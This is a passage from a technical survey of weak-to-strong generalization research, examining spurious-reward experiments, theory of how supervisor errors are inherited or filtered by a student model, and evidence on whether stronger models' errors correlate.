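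Wu and colleagues then trained on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards produced no reliable improvement, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed the model's performance. The original experiments show signs of a similar pattern. On the 2025 AIME competition, whose questions postdate all the models tested, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

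The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template lowered the untrained Qwen model's accuracy, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored what the template had taken away. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with standard evaluations. Most of the papers had under-reported the starting score, and in quite a few cases the trained model did worse than a properly evaluated untrained one. But correcting only the starting score can make the gain look too small, because better settings might raise the trained model's score too.

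Other researchers point to GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments. It limits how far one update can change the probability of a token (a word or word fragment), here to 20% either way. A token at 0.50 must stay between 0.40 and 0.60, but a token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, so the limit never stops its probability from rising. Shao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both argue that this limit, called clipping, favours whatever the model was already likely to write. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found the same bias in a simple choice problem without any language model. In their reasoning experiments with random rewards, two other algorithms left accuracy unchanged, whereas GRPO and the related PPO could raise or lower it considerably.

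*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) disputes both the contamination and the clipping explanations. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens in its Qwen runs, and turning it off often improved accuracy. Without clipping, random rewards also raised the accuracy of a version of Llama trained on a stronger model's reasoning from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. A smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test gained much less. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model's strength on the task matters more than contamination. Their Llama result is weak evidence for this, because they report contamination on MATH-500 in both the model's base version and its teacher.

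They also calculate how much random rewards disrupt training. If n of 16 answers are correct, the correct answers together lose an average of n(16 − n)/16 units of the relative reward that an accurate checker would have given them. The loss is 4 units when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. In each case, this is all the relative reward they would have received, so random rewards don't favor correct answers on average. The calculation can explain why strong models suffer less from random rewards, but not why they improve.

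In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues added that large gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not reflect real improvements in capability. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers where this training makes the model switch from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

### What carries over to weak labels

Large gains from random rewards in reinforcement learning are no reason to expect large gains from finetuning on shuffled labels. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Random rewards strengthen some of those answers and weaken others, so the model keeps training on what it already does. Finetuning on weak labels trains the student towards the supervisor's answers. If those labels are shuffled yes-or-no answers, the best prediction is a probability of 50% on every input, and plain finetuning has no clipping to favour the student's original answers.

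The confidence term trains the student on its own predictions alongside the weak labels, so it could sharpen abilities the student already had even if the labels contained no information. Experiments that use this term most need a shuffled-label control, because without one it is hard to attribute their high PGRs to the supervisor.

Low starting scores are a problem here too. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues gave finetuned students a new output layer with only two possible answers, so formatting errors could lower a prompted model's score but not a finetuned student's. This may account for part of the difference between a student's finetuned and zero-shot scores. Contamination is also a concern, because it would raise both Z and the strong ceiling. Several open-model experiments on weak-to-strong generalization use Qwen students, but the audit by Wu and colleagues covers only mathematics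 tests, so it doesn't show whether the other datasets are contaminated.

The clean arithmetic experiment is a good model for future controls. Correct signals helped, random ones didn't, and inverted ones did harm, as expected when a model's improvement depends on the signal. On MATH-500, random rewards and rewards for wrong answers both helped, which showed that most of the improvement came from something other than the reward signal.

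### How much the supervisor must supply

Two theory papers from 2026 analyse how much supervision a student needs when pretraining has already taught it part of the task. In the model that Yao and colleagues use to study pretraining, the correct answer depends only on the input's component along one direction in a d-dimensional space. A randomly initialised student starts with a correlation of about 1/√d with that direction, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. If the number of labels grows only in proportion to d, this student makes essentially no progress on a class of hard concepts with no linear or quadratic trend, even when the labels are correct. Its strong ceiling is then below the weak supervisor's performance.

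A pretrained student starts much closer. Let D be its distance from the correct direction. Within a certain region around that direction, the average pull of the weak labels towards the truth is at least

μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in, and φ limits the bias from the supervisor's errors. The pull is certain to be positive only while D is greater than φ/μ. A better supervisor has a smaller φ and can bring the student closer. If the student starts nearer than φ/μ, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the labels help, and they may pull it away. That would resemble the chess students that fell below their zero-shot accuracy, although the theorem doesn't model chess.

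For three example functions, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the function. Their starting direction has a correlation above 0.99 with the correct one, so they begin with almost the right answer, as the objection supposes. In simulations, students succeeded from up to about 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints, copies saved during pretraining, from the Pythia and OLMo model families. Weak-to-strong generalization failed at early checkpoints and appeared fairly abruptly later. Since the models' architecture didn't change, this is good evidence that students need what pretraining provides, but it doesn't show how much the labels then add.

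Awano and Suzuki study a student that knows less. Pretraining has narrowed the search from d dimensions to s for each task, but the student still has to find the right direction within those s dimensions. It needs about s^1.5 weak labels, regardless of d. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is about 1,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Without the narrowing, any method would need at least about 10,000.

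When the target is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the supervisor's error must be below about 1/√s, or 0.1 in this example. The student also generates its own inputs, and nearly all of them are relevant to the task, so the supervisor doesn't have to label a broad sample. Under these conditions the student keeps its pretrained features for other tasks, while ordinary finetuning on unrestricted inputs can damage features that resemble the target.

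In both papers, pretraining reduces how much the student must learn from labels, but the student still needs an informative supervisor. A near-chance supervisor is more likely to help a student that only needs to learn what "yes" and "no" mean.

### A fair baseline when elicitation is the aim

Burns and colleagues would accept much of the objection. They hope that a weak supervisor can "elicit what the strong model already knows", and don't expect it to teach new abilities, which a developer overseeing a superhuman model couldn't supply. On this view, the student is meant to know a lot before it sees the labels, and the labels need to bring out more of that knowledge than the developer could without them.

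The fair baseline, B, is then the best accuracy the developer could get from the student without the supervisor's labels. It should be measured with a sensible prompt, the recommended sampling settings, a token limit that allows a full answer, and possibly extra training on unlabelled text from the task. Choosing the prompt by its score on correct labels would make the baseline unfairly high, because the developer wouldn't have those labels. Few-shot prompting with weak labels isn't part of B, since it uses the supervisor. It is an alternative to finetuning that uses the same labels but takes less compute.

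The developer could also skip the student and use the supervisor's answers. Finetuning is worthwhile only if the student beats both alternatives, so the useful gain is S minus the larger of W and B. Dividing this gain by the ceiling minus the larger of W and B gives an adjusted PGR. The table uses invented results for a student with B at 75% and a ceiling of 90%.

| Supervisor accuracy (%) | Student accuracy (%) | Absolute gain (points) | PGR | Useful gain (points) | Adjusted PGR |
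|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 76.0 | 21.0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 70 | 80.0 | 10.0 | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.33 |
| 80 | 84.0 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 88 | 88.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 |

Ordinary PGR falls steadily as supervisor accuracy rises, which makes the weakest supervisor look the most effective. The useful gain is largest with the 70% supervisor, and the 55% supervisor adds almost nothing. On a plot of student accuracy against supervisor accuracy, B is a horizontal line, and near-chance supervisors help only where the student's accuracy is above that line.

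B may also be higher in today's experiments than it would be for a superhuman system, because pretraining text contains human answers to similar questions. No such text would exist for questions beyond human ability, and a prompted model might answer them as a person would. A near-chance supervisor that adds little on today's tests could therefore add more for a superhuman system, if its labels were still informative.

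## Random and systematic errors, defined by what the student can learn

A trained supervisor's mistakes are determined by the input, so they can act as random noise only for a student that can't learn which inputs produce them.

### The same mistake for two students

A random error is one that the student can't predict from the input. A systematic error follows a pattern that the student can learn. Both definitions depend on the student, so the same mistake can be random for one student and systematic for another.

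Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use the example of a supervisor that labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse is true, and gives no label otherwise. A student that adds up a weight for each word can reproduce this rule perfectly by putting heavy weights on those two words and none on the rest, so for that student all the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. Lang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the output of SentenceBERT, a model that turns a passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning. This student couldn't fit the labels exactly. In the worst of five runs, it disagreed with 12% of the labels on negative reviews and 29% of those on positive reviews.

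Whether an error is random or systematic depends on the amount of training as well as the student's features. Burns and colleagues expect that a student that simply fits the weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly if it had unlimited data, for a PGR of zero. Real students make only a few passes over limited data, and under those conditions even a large model often struggles to fit a smaller model's errors. A pattern in the errors may be too subtle to learn from 1,000 labels but easy to learn from a million, so an error can start out random and become systematic during training. This would explain the reward modeling runs in which students much stronger than their supervisors improved at first and then got worse.

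Even unpredictable errors average out only if the student does some averaging. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) describes a classifier trained to separate animals from objects in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The researchers flipped 30% of the cat labels from "animal" to "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong. Nothing about an individual cat revealed whether its label was wrong. The classifier fitted every training label, and on new pictures it called roughly 30% of cats objects, while its results on other animals barely changed. A student that followed the majority label for cats would have classified nearly all of them correctly. Fitting every label isn't always this harmful, since Wu and Sahai's linear student does so and can still approach perfect accuracy.

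### Errors that change when the supervisor retrains

Statisticians often use "random error" in a different sense, to mean the mistakes that change when the same supervisor is trained again on a fresh sample of correct labels. They call the part of the error that changes "variance" and the part that recurs "bias". Both terms describe the supervisor, regardless of which student learns from it.

The same error can be random in one sense and systematic in the other because a student usually learns from a single trained supervisor. Chance variation in the supervisor's training sample may have caused a mistake, but that happened before the supervisor labelled anything, so the mistake is a fixed pattern in the labels the student sees.

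Dong and colleagues illustrate their theory with the task of recognising a car's brand in a photograph. A model can use the logo, which is simple, or the design of the body, which is complex. The table extends this example to a case where the supervisor relies on the design, the student relies on the logo, and both can see the colour.

| | The student can learn the pattern | The student can't learn the pattern |
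|---|---|---|
| The mistake changes when the supervisor retrains | By chance, one brand's cars were mostly red in the training photos, so the supervisor overuses that brand for red cars | By chance, the training photos linked a headlight shape to the wrong brand |
| The mistake recurs | Most yellow cars are taxis of one brand, so the supervisor gives that brand to every yellow car | A few models of one brand have the body shape of another |

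The red-car mistakes are statistically random, but the student learns to repeat them. The supervisor always has trouble with look-alike car models, but most cars with a given logo still have the right label, so a student that can recognize logos can treat the exceptions as noise.

Dong and colleagues give a formula for errors like the red-car mistakes. Let d_w and d_s be the numbers of dimensions that the supervisor's and the student's features occupy, and d_o the overlap between them. If the supervisor trains on n correct labels and the student on N weak ones, then, up to a common factor,

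supervisor's variance = d_w/n

student's variance = d_o/n + (d_s/N) × (d_w − d_o)/n

For example, with d_w = 100, d_s = 50, d_o = 40, n = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the supervisor's variance is 0.1. The student's variance is 0.04 from the shared features plus 0.0003 from the rest. More weak labels from the same supervisor can remove only the 0.0003. The error behind the 0.04 changes whenever the supervisor is retrained, but no student of this supervisor can average it away.

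If the student learned from the average prediction of ten supervisors, each trained on its own 1,000 examples, both parts of the variance would fall to a tenth, but any bias that all ten share would remain. The formula mostly leaves out such bias because it assumes that both models' features can express the correct answer almost exactly.

An experimenter can separate variance from bias by retraining the supervisor a few times and comparing its mistakes. But this doesn't show which mistakes a student will inherit, because both variance and bias can produce mistakes that the student inherits and mistakes that it doesn't.

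### The inherited part of a squared error

The definition based on the student has an exact mathematical form when error is squared error and the student fits a linear function of fixed features. Each possible set of predictions can be represented as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the average squared difference between their predictions. The points the student can reach form a flat surface. Training on plenty of weak labels finds the point on that surface closest to the supervisor, which is called projection.

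*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses this picture to prove that a student must beat its supervisor by at least the amount the two disagree. The paper allows a curved set in place of the flat surface, as long as it is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. It also assumes that the set contains the correct answer. The proof has three steps.

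1. The student is the point in the set closest to the supervisor. Because the set is convex, it contains the whole line from the student to the correct answer.
2. Consider the angle at the student between the directions to the supervisor and to the correct answer. If it were less than 90 degrees, a small step towards the correct answer would also bring the student closer to the supervisor. That is impossible, because the student is already at the closest point.
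3. The angle is therefore at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct answer is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each of them.

In terms of errors,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

where the misfit is the student's squared error on the weak labels. Anything in the labels that the student fails to reproduce counts towards its gain.

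Charikar and colleagues tested this on molecules, using the 12-layer model MolBERT as the student throughout and small two-layer supervisors of different widths. They trained only the final linear layers on the task. For the eight supervisors they report on Lipop, a dataset for predicting how readily molecules dissolve in fat, supervisor error minus misfit ranged from 0.90 to 1.20, and student error ranged from 1.07 to 1.24. The supervisor with the smallest difference produced the best student, and the one with the largest produced the worst.

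The student's error exceeded the limit by 0.04 to 0.17 in all eight cases. This is possible because a real student has limited data and features that can't express the answer exactly. The excess was largest for the two supervisors with the smallest difference. One possible reason is that misfit also includes correct information that the student can't represent, and a better supervisor probably provides more of it.

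The theorem depends heavily on the quality of the student's features. When simulations reversed the two models' roles, giving the student the worse features, the misfit matched how much worse the student did than its supervisor, rather than how much better. Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a good sign only if the student's features are good enough for it to improve on the supervisor. The proof also doesn't cover classification, or students that have all their weights finetuned, whose possible predictions don't form a convex set. Charikar and colleagues report that the student's gain still matched the misfit at least roughly in some experiments with non-convex sets.

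Li and Cai drop the assumption that the student can represent the correct answer, but require the student's set to be flat. The supervisor's error then splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it. The student reproduces the part along the surface and filters out the other. If A is the error the student would make with correct labels, then

student's error = A + inherited part

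gain = filtered part − A

Systematic error is the part of the supervisor's error that the student inherits, and random error is the part it filters out. The student beats its supervisor only if it filters out more error than its own limits would cause anyway.

In Li and Cai's example of this identity, the supervisor's error of 5 has components of 4 and 1, and A is 2.

| | Larger component filtered | Larger component inherited |
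|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Inherited part | 1 | 4 |
| Filtered part | 4 | 1 |
| Student's error | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Gain | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1 − 2 = −1 |

The figures are averages over two equally likely supervisors, one with an error of 8 and one with an error of 2. If the student filters out the error of 8, training on that supervisor leaves it with an error of 2, while training on the better supervisor, whose error it inherits, leaves it with an error of 4. If the student inherits the error of 8, its own error is 10.

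Li and Cai simulated a group of supervisors and measured how well accuracy predicted each supervisor's value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some directions. Accuracy was informative in both cases, but much less so when the errors had structure.

The clean split into inherited and filtered error holds for every target and error only if the student is a projection. A penalty on large weights is enough to make it fail. In another of Li and Cai's examples, the correct answer is 1 and the student always predicts half the value of its label. With correct labels it predicts 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. With a supervisor that predicts 2, it predicts 1, which is exactly right, because the supervisor's error cancels the student's tendency to predict too low.

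*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar split in high-dimensional linear regression, where a student learns only some of the directions in its feature space. The student inherits the supervisor's error in full in those directions and filters out much of the supervisor's variance in the others. It also finds that if the supervisor's features miss something the student could have learned, the student learns to leave it out too. For example, a supervisor that can't detect sarcasm would teach the student to ignore it.

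Adding more labels doesn't remove inherited bias. In another regression framework, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) considers a student that combines its earlier training with weak labels. Both sources are biased, and combining them generally doesn't give the correct answer, however large the dataset. These results all concern squared error and mostly linear students. Finetuning all of a language model's weights can change its features, so there is no fixed surface onto which to project the labels.

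### Wrong labels with correctly labelled neighbours

Lang and colleagues' argument applies to classification and doesn't require a linear student. They define a neighbourhood for each input, such as the set of its paraphrases, and assume that the student usually gives an input and its neighbours the same answer.

Suppose a positive review has ten paraphrases, and the supervisor labels seven of them positive and three negative. A student that treats all ten alike fits these labels best by calling every paraphrase positive, which is correct. The supervisor's rule is completely deterministic, but this student can't copy its three mistakes without contradicting the seven correct labels.

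The argument fails when wrong labels cluster. If the supervisor mislabels every paraphrase of a sarcastic review, none of the review's neighbours has a correct label, and the student can learn the mistake while still labelling neighbours consistently. Lang and colleagues therefore require expansion, which means that large groups of correctly labelled inputs have many neighbours among the wrongly labelled ones. If c, the measure of expansion, is 0.8, a group containing half of the correctly labelled inputs has neighbours among at least 40% of the wrongly labelled ones.

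They also require the supervisor's error rate to be below one half within each class. As in Angluin and Laird's examples with two kinds of input, a supervisor can fail this condition even if it is right more than half the time on the whole dataset. On a balanced task, a supervisor that is right on 62% of positive reviews and 42% of negative ones has an overall accuracy of 52%, but its error rate on negative reviews is 58%.

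If α is the supervisor's error rate within a class and the student disagrees with a share d of the labels there, the student's own error rate can't exceed d + α. With expansion, and a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, Lang and colleagues lower the limit to

d + α(1 − 1.5c)

This guarantees that the student will improve on the supervisor when d is less than 1.5cα. The theorem also requires the student to fit the labels reasonably well.

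If a student sometimes treats neighbours differently, the limit rises by 2α/(1 − 2α) times the share of inputs where this happens. The multiplier is about 0.3 when the supervisor's error rate, α, is 11%, about 2 when it is 33%, and 24 when it is 48%. With a supervisor that close to chance, inconsistency on 1% of inputs would add 24 percentage points to the limit. A student might still do well under such a supervisor, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

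Lang and colleagues checked their assumptions on IMDb film reviews, using the two-word supervisor and the SentenceBERT student. They generated neighbours with a paraphrasing model and GPT-4. The student's figures are the worst of five runs, and the limit comes from a tighter version of the formula.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error rate | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Measured expansion, c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
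| Student's disagreement with the labels | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Theoretical limit on the student's error rate | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's error rate | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes on negative reviews but did slightly worse than the supervisor on positive ones. The theory correctly distinguished the two cases.

The disagreement and error rates also give a rough estimate of how often the student copied mistakes. The estimate is rough because the worst disagreement and the worst error may come from different runs. On negative reviews, the student copied about 14% of the wrong labels and got about 3% of the correctly labelled reviews wrong. On positive reviews, these figures were about 59% and 23%. The student therefore corrected about two fifths of the wrong labels on positive reviews, but its errors on correctly labelled ones cancelled out all the benefit.

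This evidence comes from one dataset and a supervisor much cruder than a language model. Finding the group with the least expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues searched for it with a heuristic. The true expansion could therefore be lower than the measured values, which would make the limits weaker.

### Experiments with equally accurate labels

Burns and colleagues used restricted linear classifiers and random label flips to vary the kind of error while keeping label accuracy the same. The restricted classifiers used only features that the student also had, so the student could in principle copy them perfectly. These classifiers trained on 10,000 science questions from SciQ and gave hard labels to another 13,000 for the student.

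The students agreed with these supervisors substantially more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have learned many of the supervisors' mistakes, which explains their small gains. Even here, agreement fell short of 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

The students had enough data to average out the noise from random flips. By the earlier formula for these flips, 13,000 labels with 70% accuracy are worth about 2,080 correct ones. With a smaller dataset, random errors could have had a much smaller advantage over systematic ones.

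The experiment that randomly flipped some of the labels from a 300-feature supervisor combines both kinds of error. If such a supervisor is 80% accurate and a fifth of its labels are flipped at random, label accuracy falls to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A student that recovers the supervisor's original accuracy, as Burns and colleagues' student roughly did, is 12 points more accurate than the labels. With a supervisor that was 68% accurate without any flips, the student would have gained almost nothing.

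These were linear classifiers on one dataset. Burns and colleagues tested six error patterns with full finetuning, and the next table shows how each relates to the student.

| Source of the errors | How they relate to the student |
|---|---|
| A real weak model | The student can learn them partly |
| Random flips | The input gives no clue to them |
| Flips on the longest inputs | Length is visible in every input |
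| Flips on the shortest inputs | Length is visible in every input |
| Flips where the ceiling model is least confident | They fall on questions the student finds hard |
| Flips where the ceiling model is most confidently correct | They contradict what the student could learn best |

The error patterns affected how training progressed as well as the PGR. With labels from a real weak model, students often improved for a while and then began to learn the weak model's errors. With flips on the longest inputs, they started learning the errors much sooner. With random flips, they often kept improving throughout training. A stopping point that suits one kind of error can therefore be too late for another, even when the labels are equally accurate.

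The last experiment made the supervisor's errors completely predictable. Burns and colleagues added to every prompt a sentence that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The student could fit its training labels perfectly by repeating the answer in the prompt. Average PGR across the tasks fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 ± 0.003, so students did no better than their supervisors. With the added confidence term, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046 ± 0.108.

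The labels, the pretrained student and its knowledge of the task were the same as before. The only difference was that the student had an easy way to predict the supervisor. A supervisor's accuracy therefore doesn't determine what a student learns, even when the student and the number of labels are fixed.

The added sentence is an extreme stand-in for a model that predicts human judgements very well. Burns and colleagues warn against reading too much into the artificial patterns. They argue that errors a student will correct are easy to invent and may look nothing like the ones people make.

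### Detecting inherited errors in a real student

A language model presumably makes both random and systematic errors, and the mixture may change as the supervisor gets stronger. On a yes-or-no task, two measures help separate them: the copy rate c and the share b of the supervisor's correct answers that the student gets wrong.

If the student can't predict the supervisor's errors, it is just as likely to be wrong where the supervisor is wrong as where the supervisor is right. Then c equals b, and the identity for student accuracy becomes S = 1 − b. Supervisor accuracy no longer appears in the formula, so it affects student accuracy only through how well the student learns the task. At the other extreme, a student that copies its supervisor completely has c = 1 and b = 0, so S = W.

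A copy rate above b doesn't prove that the student learned the supervisor's mistakes, because some questions are hard for both models. One control is the ceiling model, which shows how often the same pretrained model, trained on correct labels, fails on questions the supervisor gets wrong. The other is a student trained on labels flipped at random to match the supervisor's accuracy, which shows how much worse the model does when label errors have no pattern. The table gives invented results for 400 test questions that the supervisor gets wrong.

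| Training labels | Wrong answers out of 400 | Error rate on these questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels (the ceiling model) | 60 | 0.15 |
| Random flips at the supervisor's accuracy | 84 | 0.21 |
| The supervisor's own labels | 160 | 0.40 |

Here, 60 of the student's 160 mistakes could come from the difficulty of the questions and another 24 from noise in the labels. That leaves 76 as the best estimate of how many it made because it learned the supervisor's pattern.

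Goel and colleagues' results allow part of this comparison for real language models. Their students repeated about 28% of the supervisor's errors on questions that the ceiling model answered correctly, so difficulty alone is unlikely to explain most of those mistakes. But without a control trained on random flips, we can't tell how much of the 28% the students inherited and how much came from noisier training. An experiment that varied supervisor strength would need this control at every level, since the amount of noise changes with the supervisor's accuracy.

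## How supervisor errors change as supervisors grow stronger

A natural guess is that poor supervisors make scattered mistakes, which a student can average out, while good supervisors make consistent ones, which it may learn. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, describes a similar intuition about multiple-choice tests, that a model which does badly should spread its answers evenly over the options, and reports that it doesn't always hold. The guess combines three claims that researchers can measure separately:

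- When someone retrains a stronger supervisor, the new copy repeats more of the old copy's errors.
- Different strong models make the same errors.
- The student can predict a larger share of a stronger supervisor's errors from the input.

Most of the evidence is about retrained copies and rival models, which are easier to study than students. But a student can't always learn the errors that recur.

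### Whether retrained copies repeat their errors

A researcher can test the claim about retraining by training the same model several times with different random seeds and measuring how often a second copy misses a question that the first copy missed. This repeat rate equals the error rate if the copies' errors are unrelated, and is 100% if every copy misses the same questions.

The most thorough test by model size goes against the claim. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) pretrained five sizes of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, with ten random seeds per size. They finetuned each model five times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They split the average error into squared bias and variance. When answers count only as right or wrong, the squared bias is the probability that two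 independently trained copies both get a question wrong, so dividing it by the error rate gives the repeat rate.

| BERT size | Error rate (%) | Both copies wrong (%) | First copy wrong, second right (%) | Repeat rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 79 |
| Small | 23.2 | 17.9 | 5.3 | 77 |
| Medium | 21.1 | 15.7 | 5.4 | 74 |
| Base | 18.7 | 13.4 | 5.3 | 72 |
| Large | 16.1 | 11.1 | 5.0 | 69 |

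As BERT grew, its recurring errors fell by nearly half, while the number of errors that varied from copy to copy barely changed. The variance from finetuning even rose, from 3.6 to 4.3 points, and Zhong and colleagues generally found that it rose on their other tasks too.

The smallest BERT was more than 60% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so these results don't cover near-chance supervisors. The copies also shared finetuning data. When Goel and colleagues finetuned models on a different random half of their data, about 10% of predictions changed, but they don't break this down by model strength. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten pretraining runs at each of five small model sizes, which would allow a similar test closer to chance.

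*Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) reports that two image classifiers trained separately disagreed about as often as either was wrong. On a yes-or-no task, two copies disagree only when exactly one is wrong, so under this rule each would share half of its errors with the other. The repeat rate would then stay at 50% whatever the model's accuracy. BERT doesn't fit the rule, since its smallest copies disagreed on 10.7% of questions and failed on 25.6%, while the largest disagreed on 10.1% and failed on 16.1%. The rule requires the copies, taken together, to be well calibrated, and *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) reports that calibration can worsen as disagreement rises. The rule may therefore be least reliable for weak supervisors, whose copies could disagree often.

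Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, also split errors into bias and variance, but they resampled answers from each model instead of retraining it. They drew at least 30 answers per question from Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, changing the random seed and the examples in the prompt each time. They grouped general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a proxy for difficulty. On easy questions, larger models' errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed the same or fell with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance.

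This kind of variance enters the weak labels only if the supervisor samples its answers, which the usual classifier doesn't do. A supervisor that writes out its reasoning before choosing a label might choose differently next time, and the student can't predict which label it will choose in a particular sample. On hard questions, a larger share of the errors could therefore be random when a supervisor of this kind is stronger. A developer can remove much of this randomness before training by averaging several answers per question. When Hägele and colleagues did this with OpenAI's o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same.

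### Whether different models make the same errors

The evidence that strong models resemble each other is better, though it isn't uniform. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another with 349 models and more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

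They also estimated how agreement depends on accuracy, controlling for whether the two models came from the same company. For models from different companies on the smaller leaderboard, their estimates imply 74% agreement when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, 60% when both are average, and 52% when both are one standard deviation less accurate. On the larger leaderboard, with the other factors held fixed, the figures are 45%, 40% and 39%. Nearly all of the increase on the larger leaderboard occurs as accuracy rises above average. The weaker pairs there still agree about three times as often as they would if they chose at random, so it is hard to describe weak models' errors as noise.

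Goel and colleagues measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement would rise with capability even if their errors were unrelated. They subtract the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy and divide by the most that could remain:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

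Two models with accuracies a and b would agree by chance on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of yes-or-no questions. That is 52% for two models at 60% accuracy and 82% for two at 90%. Suppose the weaker pair agrees on 76% of questions and the stronger pair on 90%. Dividing each pair's agreement above chance by the maximum possible gives similarities of 0.24/0.48 = 0.50 and 0.08/0.18 = 0.44, so the stronger pair agrees more often but is less similar.

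The full measure, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses probabilities, so observed agreement is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on two collections of difficult questions, then compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate groups had more similar models, including in all 14 subjects of one collection. Some of this trend could have come from the similarity measure, CAPA, which uses the models' probabilities and can make unsure models look less alike than they are. For example, two identical models that gave each preferred answer a probability of 0.51 would have a similarity near zero. But similarity also rose with accuracy in a version that used only each model's top answer.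 A measure based on the distance between the models' probabilities, without CAPA's correction for accuracy, showed no clear trend.

The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. At around 7 billion parameters, Falcon's base model had a similarity of 0.04 to Llama's and 0.02 to Mistral's, compared with 0.17 and 0.16 for the instruction-tuned versions. Most weak-to-strong experiments use base models finetuned on one task as supervisors, so the leaderboard trend may overstate how alike these supervisors become.

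Other studies find no trend or the opposite one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine strong models answer questions about how sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes contained about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. On four tests where the majority vote was between 72% and 93% accurate, the equivalent number of independent votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 and did not steadily rise or fall with accuracy. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the scores of eight weaker models across 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, while those of the two best models had a correlation of only 0.12. One pair is weak evidence, but it shows that strong models can fail on different tasks.

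Models that get a question wrong can also agree on the wrong answer even when other models get it right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. A majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Multiple-choice tests can hide gaps in knowledge that all the models share, because when many models choose from only a few options, one may guess correctly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that every model failed. When the models had to write their own answers to questions from the same science test, there were some that none of them got right.

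Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists wrong keys in MMLU-Pro, one of the collections that Goel and colleagues used. When a key is wrong, two strong models can both give the right answer and be marked wrong. If 2% of keys were wrong, those keys could account for at most 4% of the errors of a model that fails half the time, but up to a quarter of the errors of a model that fails 8% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found some support for this when they inspected questions that the smallest BERT almost always got right and the largest almost always got wrong. They judged 9% of these labels wrong and another 17% debatable, compared with 5% each elsewhere.

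Bad labels can't fully explain why models' errors are correlated. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found a correlation of 0.28 between models' errors on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling mistakes.

### Whether the student can predict more of the errors

A direct test would measure the student's copy rate under supervisors of increasing strength and run the random-flip control at each level. The existing evidence is less direct.

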